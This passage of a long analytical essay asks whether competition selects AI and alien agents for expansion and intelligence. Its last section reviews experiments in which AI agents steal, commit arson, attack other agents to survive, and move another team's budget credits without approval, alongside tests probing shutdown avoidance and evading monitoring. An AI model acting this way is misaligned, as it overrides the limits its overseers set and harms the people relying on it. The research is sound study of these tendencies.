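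A goal beyond growth may even help expansion begin. A commenter asked why anyone would build machines to spread happiness when it would be easier to build ones that merely spread. Shulman replied that the first launch would take a huge effort, and that people would find it hard to get excited about launching Locusts.

Hanson agreed that patient competitors could end up with a large part of the remaining resources, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a machine is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

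Selection could favour patience whatever an agent's final goal. In the discussion of Berglas's essay, one reader doubted that a machine that divides its growth between paperclips and power could keep up with one that seeks only power. Another replied that it depends on how each values the future. In that reader's example, the paperclip machine values one paperclip today as much as two in a hundred years, while the power-seeking machine values a 25 per cent chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50 per cent chance tomorrow. The power-seeking machine would take reckless gambles, and the paperclip machine would probably win.

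Berglas has an answer to Shulman in the phrase "use it or lose it". While everyone is growing, a patient machine's final goal makes no difference to what it does. Selection therefore does nothing to preserve the goal, so machines can gradually lose it, just as fish living in dark caves lost their eyes. Suppose one copy in a million loses the goal each time the machines replace themselves. After a thousand rounds, about 0.1 per cent will have lost it. These machines gain no advantage during the growth phase, so they spread no faster than the others. But when the rest stop growing and start making paperclips, the 0.1 per cent will carry on growing and may take over.

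The paperclip machines could foresee this. A reader of Berglas's essay argued that they would guard against changes to their goal and destroy rivals while those were still weak, because this would produce more paperclips in the long run. They could also compare copies against the original, which makes errors far rarer than one in a million. All this uses some resources, so under Shulman's argument the resources needed to carry a goal are close to zero, but not zero.

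### Goals that can't wait

Shulman's argument works best for goals that an agent can serve as well later as now. To a machine that doesn't discount the future, a billion paperclips made in the distant future are as good as a billion made today. But a machine whose goal is to keep the people now living healthy has to use resources for them continually, because they would die if it put off feeding them for long.

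How badly this handicaps the machine depends on whether the spending grows with it. Suppose the machine has resources *R*, grows at a rate *g*, and must spend a fixed amount *c* each year. Its resources then change at the rate gR − c, and starting from R₀ it reaches

R(t) = c/g + (R₀ − c/g) × e^(gt).

If a machine starts with 100 units, grows at 10 per cent a year and spends 1 unit a year on its people, it has 10 + 90 × e^(0.1t) units after t years. An otherwise identical rival that spends nothing has 100 × e^(0.1t). The ratio of the rival's holdings to the machine's rises towards a limit of 100/90, or about 1.11, because the 1 unit becomes a smaller and smaller part of the machine's income as it grows.

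A machine that supports a fixed population is most vulnerable to rivals at the start. If the people need 5 units a year, the rival's lead approaches 2 to 1. If they need 10, the machine uses its whole income on them and never grows. So the machine could easily support them once it had ample resources, but it might have trouble getting to that point if it faced rivals early on.

The problem is much worse if the spending grows in proportion to the machine. A rule to leave a tenth of all new land wild, or to share a tenth of all income with a population that grows along with the economy, uses the same fraction of the machine's resources at every size. These are the goals in the table above for which the lead can reach 10,000 to 1. A rule against certain profitable methods, such as theft, can have the same effect if opportunities to steal keep turning up.

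A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will also make them now, instead of growing first, if it discounts the future faster than it can grow. More patient machines will then outgrow it.

Selection could remove goals that must be acted on now and leave goals that can wait. A machine that aims to make paperclips eventually may do nearly as well as one that aims only to grow, while a machine that aims to treat everyone it meets kindly from the first day may not. Many human values are about how people live now, so selection of this kind could work against them. It would not make machines converge on a single end, however, because many different goals can be postponed.

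### When someone has claimed everything

Growth races end when no unclaimed resources remain, and what happens next depends on whether the owners can keep what they have. If resources run out when the machine growing at 10 per cent has grown a million-fold, which takes 138 years, the machine growing at 9.9 per cent then holds about 47 per cent of the total. A patient machine in its place would hold almost exactly half.

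If claims are *secure*, the shares stay as they are. Each owner can use its resources however it likes, even filling its half with paperclips, without losing any to its neighbour. Even 138 years of selection barely changed the outcome. Shulman relied on a limit of this kind. He accepted that if there were room to expand forever, even a handicap of one part in a trillion would eventually be too much. But most of the universe is permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding.

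If claims are *insecure*, the competition continues. Suppose machines wear out, and whoever has the most resources gets more of the replacements. The faster machine's advantage then keeps compounding after every resource is owned, and 10,000 years might really bring a ratio of 22,000 to 1. A patient machine plans to stop growing and make paperclips once the race is over, but if it stops, a neighbour that puts everything into weapons may take what it has. It might have to put off its first paperclip forever, and then nobody could tell from its behaviour that it still wanted paperclips.

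A commenter raised this problem under Shulman's post, suggesting that owners might have to put all their resources into attack and defence. Shulman replied that stars are very far apart, which makes attacks difficult, and that an owner who feared losing its resources could at least use them up quickly for its own purposes. Distance would give rival machines on Earth little protection, since the freight system and the antibiotic system may draw on the same power station.

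When everything can be claimed quickly, a head start matters more than slightly faster growth. If a machine that spends 1 per cent of its income on paperclips starts a year before a rival with no such expense, the rival needs 99 years to catch up. This number doesn't depend on the growth rate, provided both would grow equally fast without the paperclips. If machines could double their resources every month, the first would have claimed everything within reach long before the rival caught up. The winner's goal would then depend on who happened to build the first machine, and very little on selection.

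### What the essay's critics say

Many commenters on the April 2026 essay thought it was attacking a view that nobody holds. One argued that even the strong version of the orthogonality thesis never claimed that competition would produce all goals equally often, a claim this commenter called trivially false. The essay's author replied by quoting a post from another forum, whose writer had polled people on what they take the thesis to mean. Of 16 respondents, 14 chose the answer that intelligence and final goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Sixteen people are too few to settle much, but the misunderstanding does seem to exist, and the essay is a fair reply to it.

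A second complaint was that the author moves between two claims. At the start, the author challenges the view that a self-improving intelligence *should be expected* to keep a narrow goal from its training. In an added note, the author challenges the view that it *can* keep one while contending for control of the universe. Showing that machines which keep such goals are unlikely would refute the first view but not the second.

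The author finds it contradictory that a machine could be clever enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal is an accident of training. In the most effective criticism of the essay, a commenter replied that the machine would notice and not care. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they go on loving them. The essay gives reasons to think that a goal might take a lot of resources to keep or be hard to translate into new concepts, but no reason to think that an agent would drop a goal because of its origin.

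Another critic questioned whether "more intelligence" is a single end. Someone who tried in good faith to keep making diamonds while becoming ever more intelligent would run into puzzles about what counts as a diamond, but could still roughly do it. Intelligence, like mathematics, can also grow in endlessly many directions. Two machines could both pursue intelligence and still disagree about how to use the next galaxy, since one might devote it to number theory and the other to predicting the weather.

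### Whether a singleton can stop thinking

The author regards the possibility of a singleton as the strongest objection. A machine with a narrow goal doesn't need to survive endless competition if it wins once and then prevents anyone from competing again. The author replies that staying in control is itself very difficult. The singleton would have to keep thinking in order to watch for new threats, repair itself, supervise its descendants and prepare for dangers that it couldn't fully predict.

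A commenter wondered whether being a singleton might be easier than the author suggested, since the largest organisations on Earth seem to have controlled a growing share of its resources over time. The author replied by listing powers that once dominated the world around them, including Rome, the Aztec Empire and Calvin's Geneva, none of which escaped selection. The British Empire was extremely inventive at its height, then stagnated and broke up, and its former parts kept competing. The author expects a singleton to face the same choice between becoming more intelligent and falling apart.

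These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because empires had outside rivals, their rulers died, and no one could check whether a new governor had exactly the same aims as the old one. A machine might have none of these problems. A very large system could still develop competing parts, as Berglas also expects, but the history of human governments provides little evidence about whether such a system could police them.

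Even if the essay is right that a singleton has to keep thinking, it doesn't follow that the singleton would value thinking for its own sake. A singleton devoted to paperclips would think as hard as its safety required, because losing control would mean fewer paperclips. This is convergence of means, which critics of the essay already accept.

A commenter on a draft of the essay thought the orthogonality thesis is true if and only if a singleton with a permanently stable goal is possible. The commenter doubted that *every* goal could be stable, since some contain contradictions that appear only when someone tries to achieve them. But it seemed possible that, with enough time and money, engineers could write a narrow goal in a language that lets a computer check the program, then build it permanently into a chip. That would favour the simple, literal goals that the essay predicts will disappear.

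### Predicting the winner and approving of it

Land and the essay's author expect intelligence to win, and both welcome it. Someone could expect this outcome without welcoming it, just as most gardeners accept that weeds will take over an untended garden but don't want them to.

Land dismisses the objection that machines with only these drives would doom humanity, saying it expresses fear and is not an argument. He is right that an outcome doesn't become less likely because it would be terrible, but the fear is a good reason to try to prevent the outcome, if anyone can.

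In the comments, the essay's author also defended the approval, writing that a universe of paperclips would be worthless, while growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can create new value. When asked, the author defined "value" as the presence of interesting things, as judged by the most intelligent agent available. On that definition, a universe full of paperclips would be very valuable if the most intelligent agent happened to be fascinated by them. The author could answer that such an agent would never be the most intelligent, but then the approval would depend on the prediction and couldn't be any more secure than it.

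Another participant gave a more careful defence, saying that "intelligence is good" seemed more convincing than "human intelligence is good", and that dogs as clever as people might deserve as much concern. A critic in the same discussion also wanted people to become more intelligent, but because of the human lives that the intelligence would be part of. The critic thought a value could survive careful reflection and be worth keeping even if no other kind of mind ever shared it.

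In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack reaches a similar position in reply to Land, who calls human concerns "monkey business". Pollack argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, he need not adopt intelligence as his own and can choose the health and happiness of human societies instead. The essay under discussion partly agrees, saying that people with more specific priorities have no excuse to stop trying to steer. If growth wins only where competition is open and claims are insecure, they would first have to change those conditions.

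## Whether efficient agents would spread through space

AI systems built on Earth usually share human makers and one planet's resources, whereas civilisations around different stars would share little except the laws of physics. Writers on alien life have therefore had to ask whether unrelated agents would expand. Nobody has found an alien civilisation, so the evidence consists of physics, models and astronomical observations that show no apparent sign of one.

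### Three kinds of growth

A system can grow by getting more from the same resources, by acquiring more resources or by spreading over more territory. If the Rotterdam freight system plans shorter routes, it moves more cargo on the same fuel. If it buys a nearby power station, it gains a lot of energy but little territory. If it puts a small sensor in every port in the world, it spreads widely but acquires almost no resources.

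A civilisation could greatly increase its energy supply before it had to leave its home star system. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) put the output of a star like the Sun at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity's energy supply at around 10¹³ watts, which was double the supply 30 years earlier. If the supply kept doubling every 30 years, it would take about 1,360 years to match the Sun's whole output. Even then, humanity could find more energy nearby. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and that the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much energy.

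Spreading, on the other hand, can't sustain a steady growth rate for long. Suppose an economy grows at a rate *g* and needs space in proportion to its size. The volume of a sphere rises with the cube of its radius *r*, so the frontier has to move outwards at a speed of

g × r / 3.

If the economy grew by 1 per cent a year, its frontier would have to move faster than light once its radius passed 300 light-years. After that, the economy could keep expanding, but its percentage growth rate would fall unless it also got more output from each star.

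### The race at the frontier

Hanson's 1998 model of interstellar settlement gives a reason settlers might spread quickly, whatever they originally wanted. In the model, a craft able to start a colony, called a *seed*, lands at an *oasis*, such as a star with planets. The colony grows and sends out its own seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it, so the first to land keeps it.

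The frontier's speed depends on how long settlers stay at each stop as well as on how fast they fly. If a colony waits *s* years and then sends seeds a distance *x* at speed *v*, its lineage advances at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v).

Suppose seeds travel 50 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 100 years, and one in 256 survives. The number of seeds a colony can launch doubles every ten years it waits. If it waits 100 years, it can launch 1,024 seeds, of which about four survive, and its lineage advances at 25 per cent of the speed of light. If it waits only 80 years, it can launch 256 seeds, of which about one survives, but its lineage advances at 28 per cent. Waiting longer produces more surviving seeds, but faster lineages reach the stars ahead first. Settlers who stay 1,000 years to build something lasting advance at less than 5 per cent.

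Hanson proves that, at a stable leading edge, one seed from each colony survives on average to found another. If more survived, some colony could leave earlier with fewer seeds and pull ahead. Settlers at the edge would also invest heavily in tougher seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the danger per light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million.

He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Settlers would use up whatever supports fast growth, such as asteroids with the right elements and good sunlight. They would leave resources that take too long to yield a benefit, which might include most of a star's light. The few settlers who remained far behind the frontier would be hurrying to catch up. Such settlers would be very efficient at covering distance but wasteful by most other standards. Similarly,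 yeast cells that draw on a shared food supply do best by eating fast.

The model also suggests that settlers would acquire nearby resources first and wouldn't leave their home system in earnest until growth there had begun to slow.

The race depends on settlers being free to compete. In an email exchange about the paper, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson explained that policing the frontier would be hard because property rights could only slow the wave of settlement, and the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton might avoid the race by building a rule into every seed before the first launch, when it would not yet have to catch anyone.

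Even an unrestrained race to settle space would select for behaviour more directly than for final goals. As Shulman argued, settlers who plan to do something else with the stars later can travel almost as fast as settlers who care only about travelling.

### One expander is enough

Even if few civilizations expand, those that do could occupy most of the universe. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that a single spacefaring species would have had time to fill our galaxy long ago. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends this argument to the whole universe.

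In his model, expanders appear at random in a small fraction of galaxies and then spread in every direction at a constant speed. Let X be the average number of expanders that arose early enough and close enough to have reached a given place by now. The chance that the place is still empty is e^(−X). If one ignores the expansion of the universe and the chance of an expander arising in the place itself, then

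X = (π/3) × n × λ × u³ × T⁴,

where *n* is the number of galaxies in a unit of volume, λ the rate at which each produces expanders, *u* their speed and *T* the time since the first could have appeared. An expander that moves ten times as fast counts for a thousand times as much.

Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe. Expanders travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half of space by now if only about one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Expanders would need to be only ten times as common to fill 99.9 per cent of space instead of half, because X rises from 0.69 to 6.9.

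If every galaxy produced a thousand civilisations, and one civilisation per million galaxies expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, only one civilisation in a billion would expand. Yet the expanders' descendants would be present in about half of all places.

Expanding agents could hold most of the territory even if advanced agents don't generally expand. This requires only that some agent expands, for whatever reason, and that nobody stops it, so it doesn't depend on intelligence or efficiency pushing agents towards expansion.

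### Why expanders might be out of sight

If expanders are so successful, it is odd that we can't see any. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call aliens *loud* if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they control, and *quiet* otherwise. Their model describes *grabby* civilisations, a type of loud civilisation. These all expand at the same speed, change how their territory looks, never arise inside one another's territory and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

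The model is motivated by a puzzle about when advanced life appears. If advanced life requires *n* hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce advanced life as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. Most advanced life should therefore appear far in the future, on planets around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no suitable planet lasts beyond 50 billion years.

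"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes an explanation for why humanity appeared so early. If grabby civilisations, which expand and prevent others from arising in the space they occupy, will soon fill the universe, a species like ours can only appear before then. The paper estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

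On this account, we don't see grabby civilisations because they expand almost as fast as their light travels. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away and advances at 90 per cent of the speed of light would reach us about 110 million years after the first light from its launch. At 10 per cent, we could see it coming for 9 billion years. An empty sky therefore suggests that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand very fast. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), an earlier model by S. Jay Olson has "ambitious" civilisations whose territories lie about a billion light-years away.

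None of this is evidence that advanced agents tend to expand, because grabby civilisations expand by definition. The model does not determine the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, that chance must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation ever existed in our galaxy. Expanders could therefore fill nearly half the universe even if almost every civilisation stayed quiet.

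The argument from timing is also open to dispute. Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps. If they are right, humanity may not be early, and there is less need for a deadline to explain its timing. The point about a single expander would still hold, because it doesn't depend on hard steps.

### Compact, inward and sustainable civilisations

Other writers argue from efficiency that advanced civilisations would stay small. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which improves what it does at home, and he thinks the city-state is more likely. He argues that natural selection gave people the desire to fill every niche and leave many descendants, and that this desire will fade once minds no longer reproduce biologically. He also expects better technology to get more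 from local matter, which would weaken the economic case for leaving.

Distance is a further reason to stay compact, though how much it matters depends on what the agent wants to do. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like ours, so a computer spread across the galaxy would be extremely slow at any computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. The delay matters much less for a search that splits into millions of independent parts. The antibiotic system, for example, could have computers at each star test a different group of molecules and collect the results later.

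Ćirković gives persuasive reasons why many civilisations might prefer to stay at home. His claim that selection would end with biology is less persuasive, since software that copies itself can still meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He calls Hanson's wildfire scenario almost a *reductio ad absurdum* of expansion, arguing that a civilisation that saw the danger would choose another path early on. A united civilisation might do so, but groups in a divided one could see the danger just as clearly and race anyway, because any group that held back alone would lose its place.

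The futurist John Smart takes compactness much further. His *transcension hypothesis*, which he presented at a Royal Society conference in 2010 (Smart 2021, *The Goodness of the Universe*) and published in 2012, proposes that development leads all sufficiently advanced civilisations into "inner space". Messerly (2016), in *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"*, quotes its description of civilisations using space, time, energy and matter in ever denser, smaller and more efficient ways, until they end in something like a black hole. Astronomers could test the hypothesis's prediction that signs of life should be rarer on planets in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilisations would already have turned inwards.

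Smart may be right that advanced technology keeps getting smaller, but better technology also makes each extra kilogram of matter more useful to an agent with an unlimited goal, such as the paperclip machine. Miniaturisation gives an agent a reason to stay at home only if it already has enough matter, or if more matter is too far away to be useful.

The *Fermi paradox* is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life could have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any civilisation, so that fast growers either slow down or collapse. They point out that not all human societies expand, citing the !Kung San of the Kalahari, and that depleting resources probably contributed to a large fall in Easter Island's population.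 On this view, the absence of any sign of intelligent life elsewhere is evidence against civilisations that keep growing exponentially, but not against slower-growing ones or the survivors of a collapse. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review, relates their proposal to the city-state model.

Even very slow growth would fill a galaxy. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so a civilisation that starts with one needs fewer than 37 doublings to settle them all. If the number of its colonies doubled only once every 200 million years, too slowly for its members to notice, it would finish in 7.3 billion years, less than the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years. To leave most of the galaxy empty, it would have to stop expanding rather than just slow down.

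Collapse doesn't necessarily stop expansion either. In Hanson's model, each settlement can exhaust its best resources and fail, as long as it has already sent out one seed that succeeds.

### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent could also acquire resources and then leave them alone. The reason comes from the physics of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information and releasing the heat into surroundings at temperature T takes at least

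E = kT ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills space today, it is a hundredth of that. One joule can therefore erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits in a warm room and 3.5 × 10²² in deep space. A refrigerator wouldn't capture the saving, because pumping the heat out into the warm room would use up the difference. Clever design can avoid most erasures, but a computer must still erase bits to correct its errors.

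Space is getting colder as the universe expands, and erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that the temperature will stop falling in about 1.4 trillion years, at around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. In principle, a joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. A more realistic machine in their paper would run at about a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, where a joule could erase nearly 300 million times as many bits as it can today. Their *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the dormancy of some animals in hot seasons, is that advanced civilisations already exist but are lying dormant until the universe is cold enough.

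These civilisations would expand before going to sleep, because more matter now means more computing later, and because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. They would also need to leave machines on guard, or latecomers might take everything while they slept. Such a civilisation would use very little of the large amount it owned. One with modest needs could sleep without expanding first, but Sandberg and colleagues warn that this would be risky if it had expansive neighbours.

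The sleepers could let stars keep shining, because a typical star loses less than a thousandth of its mass as energy over its lifetime. Collisions between galaxies are more wasteful, since they can throw matter into intergalactic space. Preventing them would take engineering that astronomers would almost certainly notice, and they have seen none. This is evidence against nearby sleepers that want to save every kind of matter, but not against those interested only in their own galaxy.

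Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument for waiting for the universe to cool before computing. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to erase information when the heat goes into surroundings at a uniform temperature, but a computer can get rid of disorder in other ways. The universe is full of things out of balance with each other, such as hot stars and cold dust, and a computer can erase information at any time by evening out those differences.

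Take two identical blocks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100, each of which needs 1 joule to warm by 1 kelvin. An ideal engine running between them could power erasures until both reached 250 kelvin. Entropy, the physical measure of disorder, would rise by

ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 0.45 joules per kelvin,

which is room for about 4.7 × 10²² erased bits. The temperature of space appears nowhere in the calculation, so waiting for it to fall gains nothing.

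Bennett and colleagues conclude that sleeping would help a civilisation only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. They also find that a cooling universe adds a reason to take control of matter, including matter that is useless today. For example, an empty box could trap some of today's radiation, which would later be warmer than newly trapped radiation and could run an engine. They admit that their model leaves out features of the real universe that might change the result.

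The two papers differ on when a civilisation should use resources, but both give it a reason to secure them early. This is some support for the idea that advanced agents would converge on acquiring resources, since the argument applies to any goal that uses up ordered energy, whether computing or what Bennett and colleagues call "galactic-scale art projects". It doesn't apply to goals that a civilisation can fully achieve with what it already has.

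### Reading an empty sky

Many explanations for why we see no sign of alien civilisations require all advanced civilisations to behave the same way, such as by staying compact, living sustainably or sleeping. Wright and colleagues call this the *monocultural fallacy*, because it assumes that behaviour plausible for one culture holds for every culture in the galaxy throughout its history. They take the point from Hart, who argued that even if the inhabitants of Vega III had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC, that wouldn't explain why they were still uninterested in 599,000 BC, or why nobody came from Sirius II.

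Suppose there are N civilisations, and each independently has a probability *q* of expanding where we could see it. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − q)^N.

If each civilisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of spreading through space, the chance that none of ten does so is 90 per cent. For a thousand civilisations, it is about 1 in 23,000. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes the same point about self-destruction by arguing that the paradox would hardly shrink if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves. Typical behaviour can explain why we see no expansion only if there are few civilisations, and in that case their rarity is most of the explanation.

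The calculation assumes that civilisations choose independently, but they might not. They could all make the same choice if physics gave every agent the same overwhelming reason to stay at home, although the reasons proposed depend on what the agents want. One civilisation could also force the others to conform. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an old civilisation might ban self-copying probes throughout its territory to protect its stores. To anyone living inside that territory, forced compliance would look like universal agreement.

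The objection is much weaker against the claim that most advanced agents expand, because a few exceptions would not refute it. The claim is therefore harder to disprove, but that is no reason to believe it.

Astronomers can look for some kinds of expansion because the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. Wright and colleagues calculate that a civilisation using more than a few per cent of a galaxy's starlight would markedly change the infrared light we receive. Ćirković argues that efficient civilisations would be nearly invisible, just as an efficient street lamp sends little light into the sky. He is right about stray light and radio signals, but a civilisation that captured all its galaxy's starlight would still have to get rid of the heat, however efficiently it used the energy. Efficiency therefore hides only civilisations that use little energy or store it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry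 and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) takes the absence of obvious galaxy-wide civilisations as evidence that easily detected ones are rare or missing, but allows that machines could still be spreading quietly.

If *N* civilisations have arisen close enough and early enough for us to see them, and each has a small chance *q* of expanding visibly, the chance that we would see no expansion is about e^(−qN). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *qN* is 3, so seeing nothing is evidence that *qN* is small, perhaps below 3. If *N* is a million, that limit puts *q* at no more than about three in a million. If *N* is zero, *q* could be anything, even 1. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life, it would not be surprising if we were alone in the observable universe.

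Even the limit on *q* × N may be too strict, because observers like us could not exist in a region that expanders had transformed. Kipping points out that if expanders had filled 99.9 per cent of space, any species like ours would live in the remaining 0.1 per cent and might see nothing unusual nearby.

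## What experiments with current AI systems show

Researchers can't observe alien civilisations deciding whether to expand, but they can put AI systems from rival companies in the same environment and record what they do. For the convergence argument, it matters whether systems from different companies behave alike and whether the more capable ones seek more resources. Today's systems are far from any physical limit of efficiency, so these experiments can't establish how systems would behave at that limit, but they can show whether behaviour is moving in the predicted direction.

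### Five societies under one set of rules

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, the start-up Emergence AI's account of its own 2026 experiment, describes five simulated societies of ten agents each. The societies differed only in the language model behind the agents. They had the same roles, such as engineer and conflict mediator, the same tools and the same starting conditions. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, though the tools made some of these possible.

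| Model | Recorded crimes | How the society fared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Ended after about 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising after 15 days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Crimes levelled off when seven agents died |

The agents all needed energy, but they behaved differently. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no laws and died because they didn't do what would have earned them energy. Staying alive would have helped them in any role, so they were either unable to do it or not inclined to. If copies of the surviving agents had refilled the empty societies, GPT-5-mini would have disappeared.

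The totals exaggerate the difference between the Grok and Gemini societies. Grok's had 183 crimes in four days and Gemini's had 683 in fifteen, so both averaged about 46 a day while they lasted. In the mixed society, Claude agents took up intimidation and theft, which they had not done among themselves. Emergence AI thinks they may have learned bad norms from the other agents. They may also have been defending themselves. Either way, the change gives some support to the idea that competition can make agents' methods more alike.

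The evidence is limited, however. Emergence AI says it ran each set-up "several times" but does not give a number, and its figures come from one run that it considers representative. The ten agents react to one another, and a single arson can start a feud, so they are closer to one observation than to ten. The models differed in ability as well as maker, and three of the four were the smaller, cheaper kind that companies call "mini", "Flash" or "Fast". Emergence AI makes no causal claims about the models.

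### Hunger, poison and treasure

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests more directly whether agents try to survive. Its simulation is based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of simple agents foraging on a grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy to stay put and 2 to move, and it dies when it runs out. It can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these options but did not tell the agents to survive.

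In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to one in six. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

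In another test, researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models obeyed every time, and the eighth, GPT-4o-mini, obeyed in half of trials. When the route crossed lethal poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still obeyed every time.

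Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models have absorbed survival instincts from human writing, and they warn that larger models are more aggressive. But their results for larger models are mixed. GPT-4.1 never attacked another agent, and the three models that always crossed the poison to reach the treasure were among the larger ones. A model could also refuse to cross without a survival instinct, because the instructions warned that an agent touching the poison would "die soon", which would stop it from collecting treasure.

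Agents with plenty of energy are a better test of expansion than starving ones, because a starving agent has a reason to seek energy whatever its other goals are. In a longer simulation with two rich patches of food, the GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had ample energy and the population had reached its cap of 60, which stopped them from reproducing. The agents running GPT-4o, a model from the same company, kept exploring.

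### Tests on newer models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examined whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its test, InstrumentalEval, consists of 76 written scenarios in which a model could, for example, avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) applied the same test to several versions of Qwen3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

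Hoscilowicz ended each scenario with a short instruction. One version encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of what it needed, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The larger model trained to follow instructions proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour in 82 per cent of its answers with the first ending and 3 per cent with the second. A short instruction could nearly remove the tendency, so it was not much of a fixed drive, at least in written answers. But Hoscilowicz did not report results without either ending, so the experiment does not show how often the model behaves this way by default.

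Hoscilowicz's results also do little to answer He and colleagues' question. With the restraining instruction, models optimised for long reasoning scored slightly higher than those trained simply to follow instructions, and larger models scored slightly lower than smaller ones. The percentages fit a total of 71 usable answers, which would mean that the larger instruction-following model gave two instrumental answers and the smaller one three. Hoscilowicz rightly warns against reading anything into gaps of a few percentage points.

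A model's written answers may differ from what it does when it can act. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service was running out of budget. The model could scale services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

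The models took shortcuts mainly when they were useful. When the researchers blocked the approved method, the number of runs with a shortcut rose from 4 to 37 out of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In another comparison, where the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in about 1 of 210 when it didn't. This is what one would expect of systems that use resources and access as means to an end, because a system that wanted credits for their own sake would have had a reason to take them in both cases.

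Models still differed in how far they would go to complete a task. When the approved method was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results do not by themselves confirm instrumental convergence. Some of the shortcuts they tested, such as keeping hidden notes for a later session, are only loosely related to acquiring resources.

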